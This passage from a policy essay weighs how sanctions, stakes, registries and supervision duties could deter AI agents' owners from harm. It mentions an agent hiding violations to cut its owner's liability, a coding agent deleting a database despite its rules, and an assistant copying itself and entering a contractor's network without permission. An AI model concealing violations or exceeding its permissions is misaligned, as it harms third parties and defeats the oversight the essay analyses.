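| 5% | $0.35 | 50% | 2.5% | $10 |
| 2.5% | $0 | 0% | 2.5% | $20 |
| 1% | $0 | 0% | 1% | $50 |

Owners in this example monitor better agents less. As the error rate falls from 10% to 2.5%, the firm keeps the whole benefit by spending less on checking, and the people it deals with are no safer. Below 2.5%, the firm no longer checks at all, so further improvements make those people safer. The best agent in the table works without monitoring but does less than half as much harm as the worst agent does with it.

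But average harm may not fall. The calculation assumes that a better agent's errors are as easy to spot as a worse agent's. Suppose a new agent makes errors in 5% of orders instead of 10%, but the errors are subtle enough to cut α from 2 to 0.5. Checking is then no longer worthwhile for the firm, so the share of orders with an uncaught error doubles from 2.5% to 5%. Harm could also rise if the firm trusted a better agent with work in which mistakes harm outsiders much more but the firm only slightly more.

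If a harsher sanction raises K to $40, the firm checks the agent with a 10% error rate more closely and halves that agent's uncaught errors to 1.25%. The firm still does not check the agent with a 1% error rate, and would do so only if K exceeded $50.

### Comparing the sanction with the harm

K is the direct cost of an error to the firm plus the expected sanction. Suppose a false quote costs the firm $5 in time spent sorting out the order. Customers and officials would impose a $150 sanction for each false quote they traced to the firm, but they trace only one in ten. K is then $5 + 0.1 × $150 = $20.

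If each false quote does $45 of harm to other people, K would be $50 with everyone's losses included. The firm would then check a poor agent until only 1% of orders had an uncaught error, instead of stopping at 2.5%. This would require a sanction equal to the harm divided by the chance of tracing it, or $45/0.1 = $450. A regulator could try to calculate this figure, but customers and lenders do not, so a reputational sanction may be far too small or far too large. If it is too large, the firm might give up a useful agent. And if a sanction that large led the firm to hide its agent, the chance of tracing the harm would fall and $450 would no longer be enough.

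### Owners who cannot pay

These calculations assume that the owner can pay. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) models an injurer whose assets are worth less than the harm an accident would cause. A person with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000, and so takes too little care and engages in risky activities too readily. Shavell's example is an electricity company with $100 million in assets, which might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses.

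The detection formula from the worked example illustrates how this affects monitoring. A hypothetical sole trader has an agent with a 5% chance each year of doing $100,000 of damage to strangers. The trader can reduce the risk by spending time reading the agent's logs, with α = 0.5 for each $1,000 worth of time. A trader who counted the full harm would spend about $1,830 worth of time a year, which would lower the risk to 2%. Under strict liability, a trader with $30,000 would spend nothing, because checking is worthwhile only for a trader with more than $40,000 to lose. Shavell proves more generally that injurers with few assets take no care and that, above a certain level, care rises with assets.

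A negligence rule does better in this model because taking reasonable care removes the liability instead of only making it less likely. A trader with $38,000 who does nothing faces an expected payment of 5% × $38,000 = $1,900, and so would rather spend $1,830 worth of time on reasonable care. The trader with $30,000 faces only $1,500 and still does nothing. Negligence does better partly because Shavell assumes that care takes effort and not money. *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, a later paper, finds that when care costs money, strict liability produces more care than negligence does.

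Insurance could make up for missing assets, but the owners who most need it have little reason to buy it. If the trader with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, 70% of the premium would go toward damages the trader would otherwise never have to pay. The law could make insurance compulsory. Shavell shows that owners would then take proper care if insurers could observe their precautions and set premiums accordingly. If insurers could not, fully insured owners would have no reason to take care, and might take less than if they were uninsured and had their savings at risk. Insurers can verify a safety device more easily than a habit. They could confirm that a purchasing agent has a cap on its requests, but would struggle to tell whether anyone reads its emails.

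The law could instead require a minimum level of assets. Shavell (2005) notes in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that this may wrongly exclude people with modest means. An owner may be able to pay for the harm an agent does on average but not for the worst case.

Vicarious liability, another of Shavell's remedies, works to the extent that the party held liable has assets and can control the party that causes the harm. Holding the owner liable solves the problem of the agent having no money. If the owner has none either, the same reasoning would support extending liability to a developer or vendor who can influence the agent.

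Being hard to catch can also make an owner judgment-proof, because the sanction must be larger to make up for the cases that go untraced. If an agent does $20,000 of harm and outsiders trace one such case in ten, the sanction must be $200,000 to match the harm on average. A firm with $80,000 could compensate the victim in full but could not pay the sanction. Escaping detection and being unable to pay are still separate problems, and Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, criticize earlier writers for treating them as one.

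Customers and licensing boards can still put pressure on such owners, because bankruptcy may protect a trader's future income from creditors but does not require customers to come back. If the trader earns $90,000 a year under a licence, losing it could cost far more than the $30,000 in the bank. The threat is much weaker against an owner who can start again under another business name.

### Why heavy liability can discourage looking

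An owner who reads an agent's logs may prevent some misconduct, but also creates evidence of the misconduct that still occurs. Arlen (1994) showed in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* that, for this reason, heavier liability can lead a company to spend less on finding misconduct.

Suppose the purchasing agent invents ten quotes a year. Outsiders discover one in ten, and each discovery costs the heating firm $10,000, so it expects to lose $10,000 a year. Regular reviews would cut the number of false quotes to six. But the reviews would also leave records and make staff aware of the problem, so outsiders would discover three in ten. The expected loss would rise to 6 × 0.3 × $10,000 = $18,000. The firm is therefore $8,000 better off without the reviews, before counting what they cost. Doubling the $10,000 sanction would widen the difference to $16,000.

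The effect of strict liability depends on the type of precaution. *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) distinguishes preventive measures, which make misconduct harder without affecting the chance that the authorities detect it, from policing measures such as monitoring, investigating and reporting. A cap on the agent's requests is preventive, and strict liability gives the firm a good reason to install one. Reading the agent's logs is a policing measure, which strict liability can discourage.

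The problem arises because the sanction stays the same when the firm's own monitoring makes detection more likely. Suppose instead that the sanction equals the harm divided by the probability of detection, and that each false quote does $1,000 of harm. A firm that does not review its agent pays $10,000 per discovery, while a firm that reviews its agent pays about $3,333. The expected loss is $10,000 a year without reviews and $6,000 with them, so reviews are worthwhile if they cost less than $4,000 a year.

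Arlen and Kraakman favour a regime that sets high penalties and reduces them for companies that monitor, investigate and report. A company that has done everything required still pays a penalty equal to the harm divided by the probability of detection, so that it considers the remaining harm when deciding how much risky business to do.

American law had already moved in this direction. The 1991 federal sentencing guidelines reduced fines for companies that carried out certain compliance duties, and by the end of 1996 at least 18 states gave some legal privilege to companies' environmental audits. Arlen and Kraakman concluded that neither approach created the right incentives to monitor, investigate and report. Arlen (2022), in *Countering Capture*, still calls criminal liability an important part of deterring corporate misconduct.

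Leniency may not work as well for the other sanctions. A regulator or licensing board can announce a discount for owners who report their agents, and an insurer could write one into a policy. But the heating firm's customers make no such promise, and some would leave after reading its report. Reporting also achieves less with AI agents. When companies report misconduct, the threat of prosecution helps deter their employees, but it would not deter the purchasing agent. A report could still help the supplier recover its money and the developer correct the model. But these benefits go mainly to others, so the firm would need a generous discount to report.

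Another approach is to reward care before anything goes wrong. Huang and colleagues add a payment for checks that the institution can observe, and find that more workers check and fewer delegate in ways that harm the institution. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, propose a similar reward for companies that provide agents. In their model, a provider captures only part of the social value of making its agent safer, so it invests too little in safety. A certified agent could use its owner's account on a platform, and the platform could not refuse it merely for being automated. Certification would require, among other things, auditable records and limits on the rate of requests. The reward does not depend on catching misconduct, but it requires a certifier that can tell a safe agent from an unsafe one.

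### Making the agent follow the law

The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe doubts that sanctions on principals are the best way to constrain AI agents. He argues that an agent capable enough to work out how its actions will affect its principal would take the principal's expected liability into account, but could reduce that liability by hiding a violation as well as by avoiding it. An agent that had to follow the law itself would gain nothing from hiding a violation, because it would still have broken the law. O'Keefe adds that an agent must judge whether an action is unlawful before it can estimate its principal's liability, so it would be simpler for the agent to apply the law directly. He accepts that incentives for principals may matter if AI agents come to do most of the world's autonomous work, but expects such incentives to be either ineffective or inferior to law-following agents.

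If an office manager told an AI purchasing agent to subtract expected fines from its savings, the agent would do equally well by halving the number of false quotes or by halving the chance that anyone discovered them. So a flat ban on inventing quotes would be a better instruction.

Sanctions on owners may still be necessary, because owners choose and configure their agents. *Beyond master-servant* (2005) similarly argues that organisations with human agents "are not passive bystanders", because they ultimately determine whether those agents try to take worthwhile precautions. An owner who loses nothing when an agent breaks the law has little reason to pay extra for one that obeys it, or to set a target that the agent can meet honestly. Giving an agent rules also does not guarantee that it will follow them. The coding agent at PocketOS deleted the database despite its safety rules.

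Sanctions too small to make owners check can also increase demand for law-abiding agents. In the worked example, the agent with a 10% error rate costs the heating firm about $1.19 per order in checking and uncaught errors, while the agent with a 1% error rate costs $0.20. The firm would therefore pay up to 99 cents more per order for the better agent. If the sanction raised K from $20 to $40, the firm would pay up to $1.14 more, even though it would still never check that agent's work.

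## Tracing an agent to its owner

In the economic models, the chance of tracing misconduct was an assumed value. In practice, it depends partly on whether owners can run an agent under a name that nobody connects with them, and replace that name once it has a bad record. The heating firm could hardly do this with its regular suppliers, who know its address and its staff. But suppose it also sells surplus parts on an online marketplace where agents trade under user names. If its agent takes payment for pumps that it never sends, the firm can close the account and open another.

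### Cheap pseudonyms

This problem is older than AI agents. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 1999; final journal version 2001) analysed internet communities where people can freely change their names. In its model, each round pairs players at random. Both earn 1 if they cooperate and 0 if they both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat earns 2 and the other loses 1. After each round, some players leave and newcomers replace them. Everyone can see the past behaviour under each name, but nobody can tell a real newcomer from a cheat with a new name.

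If players have to keep their names, they can sustain cooperation with a mild rule under which they cheat only those who broke it in the previous round. The rule fails when new names are free, because a player can cheat, collect the extra 1, and return as a newcomer with whom everyone cooperates.

Cooperation can survive if established players treat newcomers badly, which makes an old name with a good record worth more than a new one. If a tenth of the players leave each round and mistakes are very rare, established players have to cheat about 58% of the newcomers they meet to make changing names unprofitable. Average earnings then fall from 1 to about 0.95 per round. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large community where people occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement does noticeably better.

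Honest newcomers bear most of this burden. On eBay, for example, a seller might wait for a newcomer's cheque to clear before sending the goods. After a girl deceived an online support group for parents of premature babies, the group began checking that its members were such parents, and the suspicion put off some newcomers.

A marketplace could charge an entry fee instead, but a fee high enough to deter a rich cheat may exclude honest people with little money. The marketplace could also require a bond that the owner forfeits for misconduct. This costs honest owners less, but somebody has to decide whether misconduct occurred.

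### When cheating pays

*Tempting the Agent*, by Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, applies similar reasoning to AI agents. An agent builds a reputation, which attracts business, and whoever controls the agent can at any point take the clients' money and start again. The model treats the agent and its controller as a single decision-maker. For present purposes that is the owner, who faces the following quantities in each period:

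- v is the money that clients entrust to the agent. It rises with the agent's score and with the length of its record.
- θ is the share of that money the owner could take by cheating.
- f is the fee that an honest owner earns on each dollar handled.
- κ is the stake, meaning money deposited in advance and forfeited on misconduct, as a share of v.
- a is what the owner gives up on each staked dollar by not using it elsewhere.
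- R is the cost of re-entering the market after cheating.

An owner who cheats gets (θ − κ)v − R. An honest owner gets fv − aκv, less the cost of doing the work well. Leaving that last cost aside, cheating pays in the current period if

(θ − κ)v − R > fv − aκv.

Dividing by v and collecting the terms in κ gives

κ < (θ − f − R/v) / (1 − a).

Suppose θ is 0.5, f is 0.05, R is 0.1, a is 0.02 and v is at its maximum of 1. The threshold is then (0.5 − 0.05 − 0.1)/0.98 = 0.357, so the stake must be about 36% of the money handled. If v = 1 stands for $100,000 a month, an owner who cheats takes $50,000, forfeits a stake of about $35,700 and spends $10,000 to come back, which leaves about $4,300. An honest owner earns $5,000 in fees and gives up about $700 by locking up the stake, which also leaves about $4,300.

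The required stake depends on how much money the agent handles. With the same figures, an owner whose agent handles $50,000 a month needs a stake of about 26% to stay honest. Below about $22,000 a month, the owner needs no stake, because coming back costs more than the owner would gain by cheating. If coming back costs nothing, the required stake is about 46% regardless of how much the agent handles.

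The same 46% applies to an owner who plans to leave the market for good and so never pays to come back. All these thresholds leave out future reputation and the effort saved by cheating. Because of that saved effort, the stake needed to make cheating unprofitable in the current period may be somewhat higher.

### Adding future business

*Tempting the Agent* includes in its full model the future fees that an owner loses by cheating now. Its results are clearest for markets where reputation changes slowly and a cheat has to restart under a new name with hardly any record. Let β be the value today of a dollar received next month. An owner with β = 0.95 values fees of $5,000 a month, continuing indefinitely, at $100,000. This is twice the $50,000 the owner could take by cheating, so the owner stays honest even without a stake, and more business strengthens the incentive. With β = 0.8, the same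 fees are worth only $25,000. More business then makes cheating more tempting, because it increases what the owner can take by more than it increases the value of staying. Clients who trust an agent with more money because of its good record may therefore give an impatient owner a reason to cheat them.

In the paper's numerical solutions, larger stakes generally shrink the range of reputations at which cheating is the best choice. Cheating is also generally less attractive to an owner who must then start again under a new name than to one who can keep the old name with a damaged score, because the old name still has a long record behind it. An owner who could choose would presumably use whichever name was worth more.

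The paper also shows that among owners who always stay honest, a larger stake never raises the effort they put into the work and may lower it. Locking up money makes each extra dollar of business less profitable, so a good reputation is worth less to them. A marketplace should therefore set the stake just high enough to prevent cheating. That level is hard to find in practice because it depends on how patient owners are and how much they could take by cheating, and the paper does not estimate either from a real market.

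Unlike most other sanctions, a stake works even if nobody knows who the owner is, and the deposited money can be collected even if the owner has no other assets. But in the model, the stake depends on how much clients entrust to the agent, so it would do little for the retired engineer, whose loss is unrelated to the size of the heating firm's orders.

### A public registry of agents

ERC-8004, in use since January 2026, is a standard for registering AI agents on Ethereum and compatible blockchains, which are shared databases that no single company controls. Anyone can register an agent and receive a token for it. The token records the blockchain address that controls the agent and can link to a file describing the agent's services. An address is a string of characters that anyone can generate, and the registry does not identify who controls it. Owners can also transfer the token, along with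 the agent's feedback.

Any address can leave feedback on an agent, except those of its owner and authorised operators. An entry consists of a number and two optional labels, such as "uptime". A reviewer can attach proof of having paid the agent but does not have to. An owner can therefore praise their own agent by using another address.

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every registration and feedback entry on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. They found 173,473 registered agents, but only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid file that listed at least one service. To look for coordinated reviewers, they traced who first sent money to each reviewer's address and flagged reviewers whose funding led back to the same source.

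| Blockchain | Feedback entries | Addresses that wrote them | Reviewers flagged as coordinated | Rated agents with no feedback left once flagged entries are removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 3,058 | 618 | 73.5% | 15.8% |
| BNB Smart Chain | 29,444 | 76 | 59.2% | 77.9% |
| Base | 122,798 | 3,073 | 90.6% | 86.8% |

A common source of money does not prove that reviewers are working together. But the largest groups also gave similar scores with the same labels to many agents, which looks more like the work of software than of independent customers. At least 98.7% of the entries on each blockchain included no evidence of a payment or a completed task.

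Feedback was also cheap, typically less than six cents an entry on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two blockchains. Among agents with scores on what appeared to be a 100-point scale, the typical agent needed only one more perfect score to raise its average to 90. Ruining a reputation is just as easy, because the registry accepts almost any number as a score. The agent with the most reviews had 1,552, averaging 99.9, and a single entry of about −155,000 would have reduced that average to zero.

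Later counts show a larger registry but still few reviewers. *Web3 × AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, since updated) counted 505,567 feedback entries from 21,872 addresses on 16 blockchains up to 1 September 2026. At most 321,100 addresses had registered agents. On BNB Smart Chain, 108 addresses had written all 29,626 entries. The totals depend on how researchers count. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found 527,270 entries a month earlier, 79% of them on Base, but only 11,705 on BNB Smart Chain.

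In *Tempting the Agent*, reputation keeps owners honest because a good record takes time to rebuild. On these blockchains, an owner can apparently buy a good record for a few cents, so a cheat loses little by starting again, and the registry requires no stake to make up for this. Still, the data do not show that owners are cheating clients. Xiong and colleagues found that the median agent on Base had received only $0.70 in payments, so most owners had very little to take, and the study did not examine whether false feedback had cost anyone money.

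### Claimed agents on Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, asked people to claim their agents. To do so, a person had to post a tweet naming the agent, according to *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026). The tweet links the agent to a Twitter account, which may not be in the person's real name.

The best-known figure about Moltbook is that it had 88 agents for every human owner. It comes from *Hacking Moltbook*, a report by the security company Wiz, which found the site's database open to anyone on the internet. The database contained 1.5 million registered agents and 17,000 human owners, but this ratio does not show how many agents a typical owner ran. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) describes linking an agent to a person as optional, so the 1.5 million may include many agents that nobody had claimed. Wiz also found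 that anyone could register millions of agents with a simple program.

Most of the registered agents were inactive. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* found that only 20,894 had posted by 2 February. If all of those belonged to the 17,000 owners, there were about 1.2 active agents per owner, although the two sources may not cover the same agents. Over the 61 days to 29 March, *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) observed 175,036 agents posting or commenting, still far fewer than the site advertised. The ratio of 88 to 1 is better evidence of how easy it was to register an agent than of how many agents people ran.

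Even a correct claim of ownership does not establish who wrote a particular post. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, examined the timing of posts. The software that most of these agents used wakes them at regular intervals, so irregular posting suggests that a person was prompting the agent. Among 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 54.8% posted irregularly and 15.3% regularly. This evidence is indirect, since technical faults might also make an agent post irregularly. Dictating a post is no reason to hold an owner less responsible for it.

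Impersonation by outsiders is a more serious problem. The leaked database included the tokens agents used to prove their identity, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* points out that anyone with a valid token could act as someone else's agent. Customers might then punish an owner for a stranger's post. An owner whose agent did misbehave could also blame the leak.

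### Tying agents to owners

In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues proposed giving an identifier to each running instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session. People who deal with the system could use the identifier to look up information about it, including whom to contact if something goes wrong. If the purchasing agent had sent an identifier with every request, the engineer could have found it in the website's log and reported the problem, perhaps before the site crashed. But an owner who expects trouble would leave the identifier out, so websites would have to turn away agents without one. To do that, they would need to distinguish these agents from ordinary visitors.

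Another approach is to check who the owner is before an agent can operate. Banks already have to verify their customers' identities, so that investigators of fraud and money laundering can connect payments to people. Arbel and colleagues compare these rules with the task of linking each AI action to a human. Companies that sell access to models, rent out computers or process payments could make similar checks. These checks would probably catch careless owners more often than determined ones, who could register a shell company, borrow someone else's identity or run a freely available model on their own computer. Payment companies may be best placed to check, because even an agent on a private computer usually needs them to buy anything.

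Arbel and colleagues propose building identification into the law through corporations run by AI agents, which they call A-corps. An A-corp could own property, make contracts and face lawsuits in its own name, but identifiable humans would have to own it. Its AI manager would need the A-corp's digital certificate to sign a contract, apply for a loan or spend the A-corp's money. The manager could give other AIs limited permission to use the certificate. Anyone who received an order made with the certificate could trace it to the A-corp's owners. Arbel and colleagues do not expect enough owners to adopt this voluntarily and discuss making it mandatory.

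A-corps would help the supplier more than the engineer, because the supplier could refuse to negotiate with any agent that did not present a certificate. But an agent does not need a certificate to overload a website, and the proposal treats an A-corp as having done nothing if the certificate is missing. The engineer would benefit only if websites also demanded certificates, or if courts accepted other evidence of whose agent it was.

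### When finding the owner is not enough

Arbel and colleagues argue that the law must also be able to tell agents apart and sanction them directly. They imagine someone who lets an AI assistant improve a slow internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and consults agents built on other companies' models. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can establish which one approved the connection to the contractor's network.

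They argue that the owner did not choose the illegal connection and may have had no realistic way to prevent it. Penalizing the owner would then change little, whereas they expect a capable agent to avoid a penalty that hinders its own task.

Their story is an imperfect example. The FBI easily found the house, so it knew who the owner was but not which agent was at fault. The owner had also declined an offer to review the technical details. A review might not have helped someone without the relevant expertise, but the owner could have chosen an assistant that couldn't join other people's networks.

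An owner who cannot prevent a harm can still decide whether to use the agent at all. Suppose the purchasing agent does $9,000 of harm to other people each year, and the heating firm could not reduce it by checking more. If the firm has to pay for the harm, it will give up an agent that saves it $6,000 a year and keep one that saves it $12,000. This result is sensible if the harm is unavoidable. Under a negligence rule, the firm might owe nothing, and it would then keep the agent in both cases.

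Arbel and colleagues have a stronger case when the agent could have avoided the harm cheaply but the owner could not. Suppose the agent can tell which orders are risky but the firm cannot, so the firm cannot instruct the agent to avoid them. Avoiding them would cost the firm only $500 a year. A sanction that the agent took into account could prevent the $9,000 of harm. Making the firm pay might also work, since it would gain up to $8,500 a year by switching to an agent that avoids risky orders on its own, but only if such an agent exists and the firm can recognise it.

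Whether an A-corp would do better depends on how its AI managers behave. Arbel and colleagues reason that AIs need money and computing power to achieve almost any goal, so managers would avoid fines and share control only with AIs that had the same goals. They also expect badly run A-corps to waste their resources and fail. These are predictions about institutions that do not yet exist, and an A-corp could do a lot of damage before it failed.

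The proposal also has a gap in the cases it is meant for. The human owners could be held responsible for harm they could reasonably have prevented. For other harm, the victim's compensation would seem to depend on the A-corp's own assets, which an owner could keep small, for instance by regularly paying out the profits. A minimum level of assets or compulsory insurance would reduce this problem. A court could also hold the human owners strictly liable, but then much of the deterrence would again come from sanctions on humans.

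### Privacy

Linking agents to owners creates records that can leak. Fortune (2026) reported that Moltbook had exposed more than 35,000 email addresses and thousands of private messages. CTech's *Wiz finds major flaw in Moltbook* gave a lower figure of more than 6,000 owners' email addresses. People who had registered so that others could identify their agents lost control of personal information.

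Owners may also have good reasons to keep their names out of ordinary transactions. Friedman and Resnick note that online support groups for people with AIDS could not function without a guarantee of anonymity. Someone who asks an agent to find HIV medicine may not want every pharmacy it contacts to learn the patient's name. The heating firm might not want competitors to see which parts its agent has been pricing. A public registry like ERC-8004 is particularly unsuitable for such information because a blockchain keeps its records permanently.

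Friedman and Resnick propose letting people stay anonymous but giving each person only one name per community. They compare the method to an envelope with carbon paper inside. A person writes a new name on a sheet, seals it in the envelope and signs the outside. A trusted intermediary checks the signature, confirms that the person has not applied before, and signs the envelope too. The carbon paper copies the intermediary's signature onto the sheet. The person can then show the sheet as proof of having a valid name, even though the intermediary never saw the name. Encryption can do the same electronically. For AI agents, the certificate would have to cover all the agents that one owner runs. Otherwise, an owner could abandon one agent's name and carry on under another's.

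With such a certificate, the marketplace could permanently exclude the heating firm for taking payment for pumps it never sent, without learning which firm it was. But a buyer who had lost money could not sue, because nobody could identify the seller. An intermediary could make lawsuits possible by keeping a sealed list of owners and opening it only on a court's order, but the list could leak. Exclusion may be enough for a marketplace that mainly wants to keep out cheats, especially if it also holds a stake from which it can refund buyers. The engineer has no stake to draw on and needs compensation, so somebody has to know whose agent crashed the website.

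## Brokerage firms and the duty to supervise

Everyone who sells shares or bonds to the American public must register through a brokerage firm, and a free website lists each salesperson's employers and known misconduct. The firm has a legal duty to supervise its salespeople and can lose its licence if it fails to do so. This is probably the longest-running system to combine supervision, public misconduct records and licences, and economists have studied it closely. The firm roughly corresponds to an AI agent's owner, and the salesperson to the agent.

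The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, enforces the rules. So does the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces detailed rules for brokerage firms under the SEC's oversight. Legally, the salespeople are brokers, but many call themselves financial advisers.

### What firms must do

The duty to supervise dates from the 1960s, when brokerage firms were expanding and often supervised distant branches poorly. According to *Failure to Supervise Liability for Legal and Compliance Personnel* (Roberts, 1992), a speech by an SEC commissioner, the agency asked Congress in 1963 for penalties milder than suspending or revoking a firm's registration, and for the power to bring cases against individuals as well as firms. Congress granted both requests in 1964. A regulator that can only close a firm or leave it alone will seldom act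 over a small lapse, so the milder penalties probably made the threat of punishment more credible.

The SEC can sanction a firm or a supervisor for failing to reasonably supervise someone who breaks securities law. The statute, published on govinfo, provides a defence with two requirements. First, there must have been procedures, and a system for applying them, that could reasonably be expected to prevent and detect the violation where practicable. Second, the accused must have carried out their own duties under those procedures and had no good reason to think that anyone was ignoring them.

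The duty to supervise resembles negligent supervision more than vicarious liability, because a firm that took reasonable care has a defence. But the SEC does not have to prove that the firm knew about the misconduct. Workforce Bulletin describes a case in which the SEC held a brokerage and its chief executive responsible for an employee's fraud. Neither admitted knowing about the scheme, but the SEC concluded that they lacked adequate procedures to prevent and detect it.

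A brokerage firm that doesn't look for misconduct may lose the defence. A supervisor who never reads a broker's messages has probably not followed the firm's procedures, and one who reads a suspicious message and does nothing has reason to think that something is wrong. This partly answers Arlen's concern that liability can discourage firms from looking.

FINRA's *3110. Supervision* requires a firm to keep written procedures and assign every registered person to a named supervisor. A licensed manager must review the firm's securities transactions and record each review in writing. The firm must also check letters and emails for customer complaints and other matters that need attention. It must inspect its branches at least every three years, or every year if they supervise other offices. Supervisors may not oversee their own work or anyone who decides their pay, and the firm must guard against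 leniency towards brokers who bring in a lot of revenue.

Under a similar rule, the heating firm would have to name someone to supervise the purchasing agent, review its orders and sign for them. The office manager, whose target the agent is trying to meet, might care too much about the savings to do this well. Having a second copy of the agent check the orders would also be hard to reconcile with the ban on supervising oneself.

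It is not always clear who counts as a supervisor. Roberts discusses a compliance officer at the firm PaineWebber whose job was to monitor a particular broker. The officer didn't fully investigate customers' complaints but did recommend that the firm dismiss the broker. In 1991 four SEC commissioners agreed that the officer was not liable. Two thought the officer had acted reasonably, and the other two thought the officer was not a supervisor because the officer had no power to hire, fire, reward or punish the broker.

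The SEC settled on a broader test the following year, in a report on the investment bank Salomon Brothers. Three of the bank's executives had just agreed to penalties to settle allegations of failing to supervise, in a case about false bids at auctions of US government debt. Under the broader test, a supervisor is anyone with enough responsibility, ability or authority to affect the employee's conduct. Nobody can meaningfully reward or punish the purchasing agent, so it might have no supervisor under the narrower test. The office manager who sets its target and the technician who controls its passwords might both qualify under the broader one.

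### Licences and public records

Brokers must register individually, which normally requires passing an exam, and their managers take a further exam on supervision. Before registering a recruit, a firm must look into the person's character and experience. It must also obtain the notice the previous employer filed when the person left, or show that it made reasonable efforts to get it. The SEC can suspend a broker or supervisor for up to a year, or bar them from the industry. A firm breaks the law if it employs someone it knew or should have known was barred.

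FINRA publishes much of this history on BrokerCheck, a free website. It covers 23 kinds of disclosure, including customer disputes, criminal cases and regulatory penalties. Some disclosures are only allegations. *Has Expungement Broken Brokercheck?* explains that a customer's complaint stays on the record unless the broker gets it expunged. To do that, the broker must persuade arbitrators to recommend its removal and then have the award confirmed.

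Since 2022, FINRA's Rule 4111 has imposed extra obligations on firms with bad records. Each year FINRA looks for firms with far more recorded misconduct than others of similar size. It can require such a firm to deposit cash or securities that the firm cannot withdraw without FINRA's consent, or to accept other restrictions. The deposit is similar to a stake, although FINRA bases its size on the firm's history and circumstances rather than on how much money customers entrust to the firm.

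A firm that meets the criteria for the first time can avoid the restrictions by dismissing enough brokers with bad records. It may not rehire them for a year, but other firms may hire them. This option makes sense if the aim is to reform a particular firm. Whether it protects customers in general depends on where the dismissed brokers go.

### Misconduct and its consequences

In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, Egan, Matvos and Seru (2016) used BrokerCheck data, which included each adviser's employers, to follow about 1.2 million financial advisers registered in the United States between 2005 and 2015. Because a disclosure doesn't always mean wrongdoing, they counted only six of the 23 kinds as misconduct, including regulatory offences, criminal offences and disputes that ended in the customer's favour.

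About 7% of advisers had a misconduct record. The median settlement paid to customers was $40,000 and the average was $550,000, so a small number of very large cases accounted for most of the money. Between a quarter and a third of advisers with records had offended more than once. An adviser with a record was five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct, and this held even among colleagues at the same firm, in the same place and at the same time. Misconduct would be spread more evenly if it were mostly due to honest mistakes or bad luck.

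Firms did respond to misconduct. Around half of the advisers who committed it in a given year had left their firm by the next, compared with 19% of advisers with no recent misconduct. The more expensive the misconduct was, the more likely the adviser was to leave. In an interview about later work, Egan counts being fired for cause as a kind of misconduct, so the link between misconduct and job loss may be partly true by definition. But the pattern was similar when the study counted only clear dishonesty, such as fraud and unauthorised trading.

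Other firms were more forgiving, and 44% of the advisers who lost their jobs after misconduct found work at one within a year. If 50 of every 100 advisers who commit misconduct lose their jobs, about 22 of those 50 are advising customers again within a year, so about 72 of the 100 remain in the industry. But those who were rehired waited longer for new jobs than other advisers who changed firms, and they ended up at less desirable firms that paid less.

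The firms that hired these advisers tended to already employ others with misconduct records, and were less likely than other firms to dismiss advisers for new misconduct. At some well-known firms, such as Oppenheimer and First Allied Securities, more than one adviser in seven had a record, compared with about one in 36 at USAA Financial Advisors. Advisers were also more than twice as likely to commit misconduct if their firm's executives had records. All these firms were subject to broadly the same supervision rules. The differences persisted after Egan and colleagues allowed for firms' structure, regulatory supervision and whether their advisers dealt with clients.

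A fall in misconduct at one firm can therefore be misleading. Suppose a strict firm and a tolerant firm each employ 1,000 advisers, 100 of whom have misconduct records. The strict firm dismisses 50 of its 100 and replaces them with advisers who have clean records. At the rehiring rate in the study, 22 of the 50 find new jobs. Suppose the tolerant firm hires all 22 to replace retirees with clean records. The strict firm's rate falls from 10% to 5%, and the tolerant firm's rises from 10% to 12.2%. Across both firms, the number of advisers with records falls by 14%, from 200 to 172, although no adviser's behaviour has changed.

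The fall of 28 benefits customers because repeat offending is so common, but it comes from removing people rather than deterring them. An owner of AI agents could achieve a similar improvement by replacing a bad agent with a better one. That would protect the owner's customers, but the bad agent's maker might sell it to someone less demanding.

### Why tolerant firms keep their customers

Firms with many offenders still have customers, even though the records are public. Egan and colleagues suggest that many customers either do not know the records exist or cannot interpret them. Some firms can then use a clean reputation to attract customers who check, while others serve customers who do not.

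Several findings fit this explanation. Misconduct was more common at firms that advised ordinary households than at firms with wealthier or institutional clients. It was also more common in counties with many elderly residents and in those with less education. In many counties in Florida and California, roughly one adviser in five had a record of misconduct. Counties below the national averages for both income and college education had about 1.07 cases of misconduct a year for every 100 advisers, compared with 0.90 elsewhere.

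This evidence is suggestive, as Egan and colleagues acknowledge. Elderly customers might attract dishonest advisers because they have more savings to steal, not because they check less. The difference between 1.07 and 0.90 is also not very large. But the explanation would apply to AI agents with little change, because it depends on what customers notice rather than what brokers fear. A firm whose customers never check would have little reason to pay for a more honest agent.

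In *Service quality in the financial advisory industry* (2024), an interview published by the American Economic Association, Egan doubts that a stricter legal duty would do much about misconduct. Holding every adviser to a fiduciary standard, which means acting in the client's best interests, might lead to better investment advice. But advisers who commit misconduct are already breaking a lower standard, so raising it might not change what they do. Egan thinks disclosure is a more promising place to start.

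### Naming the worst firms

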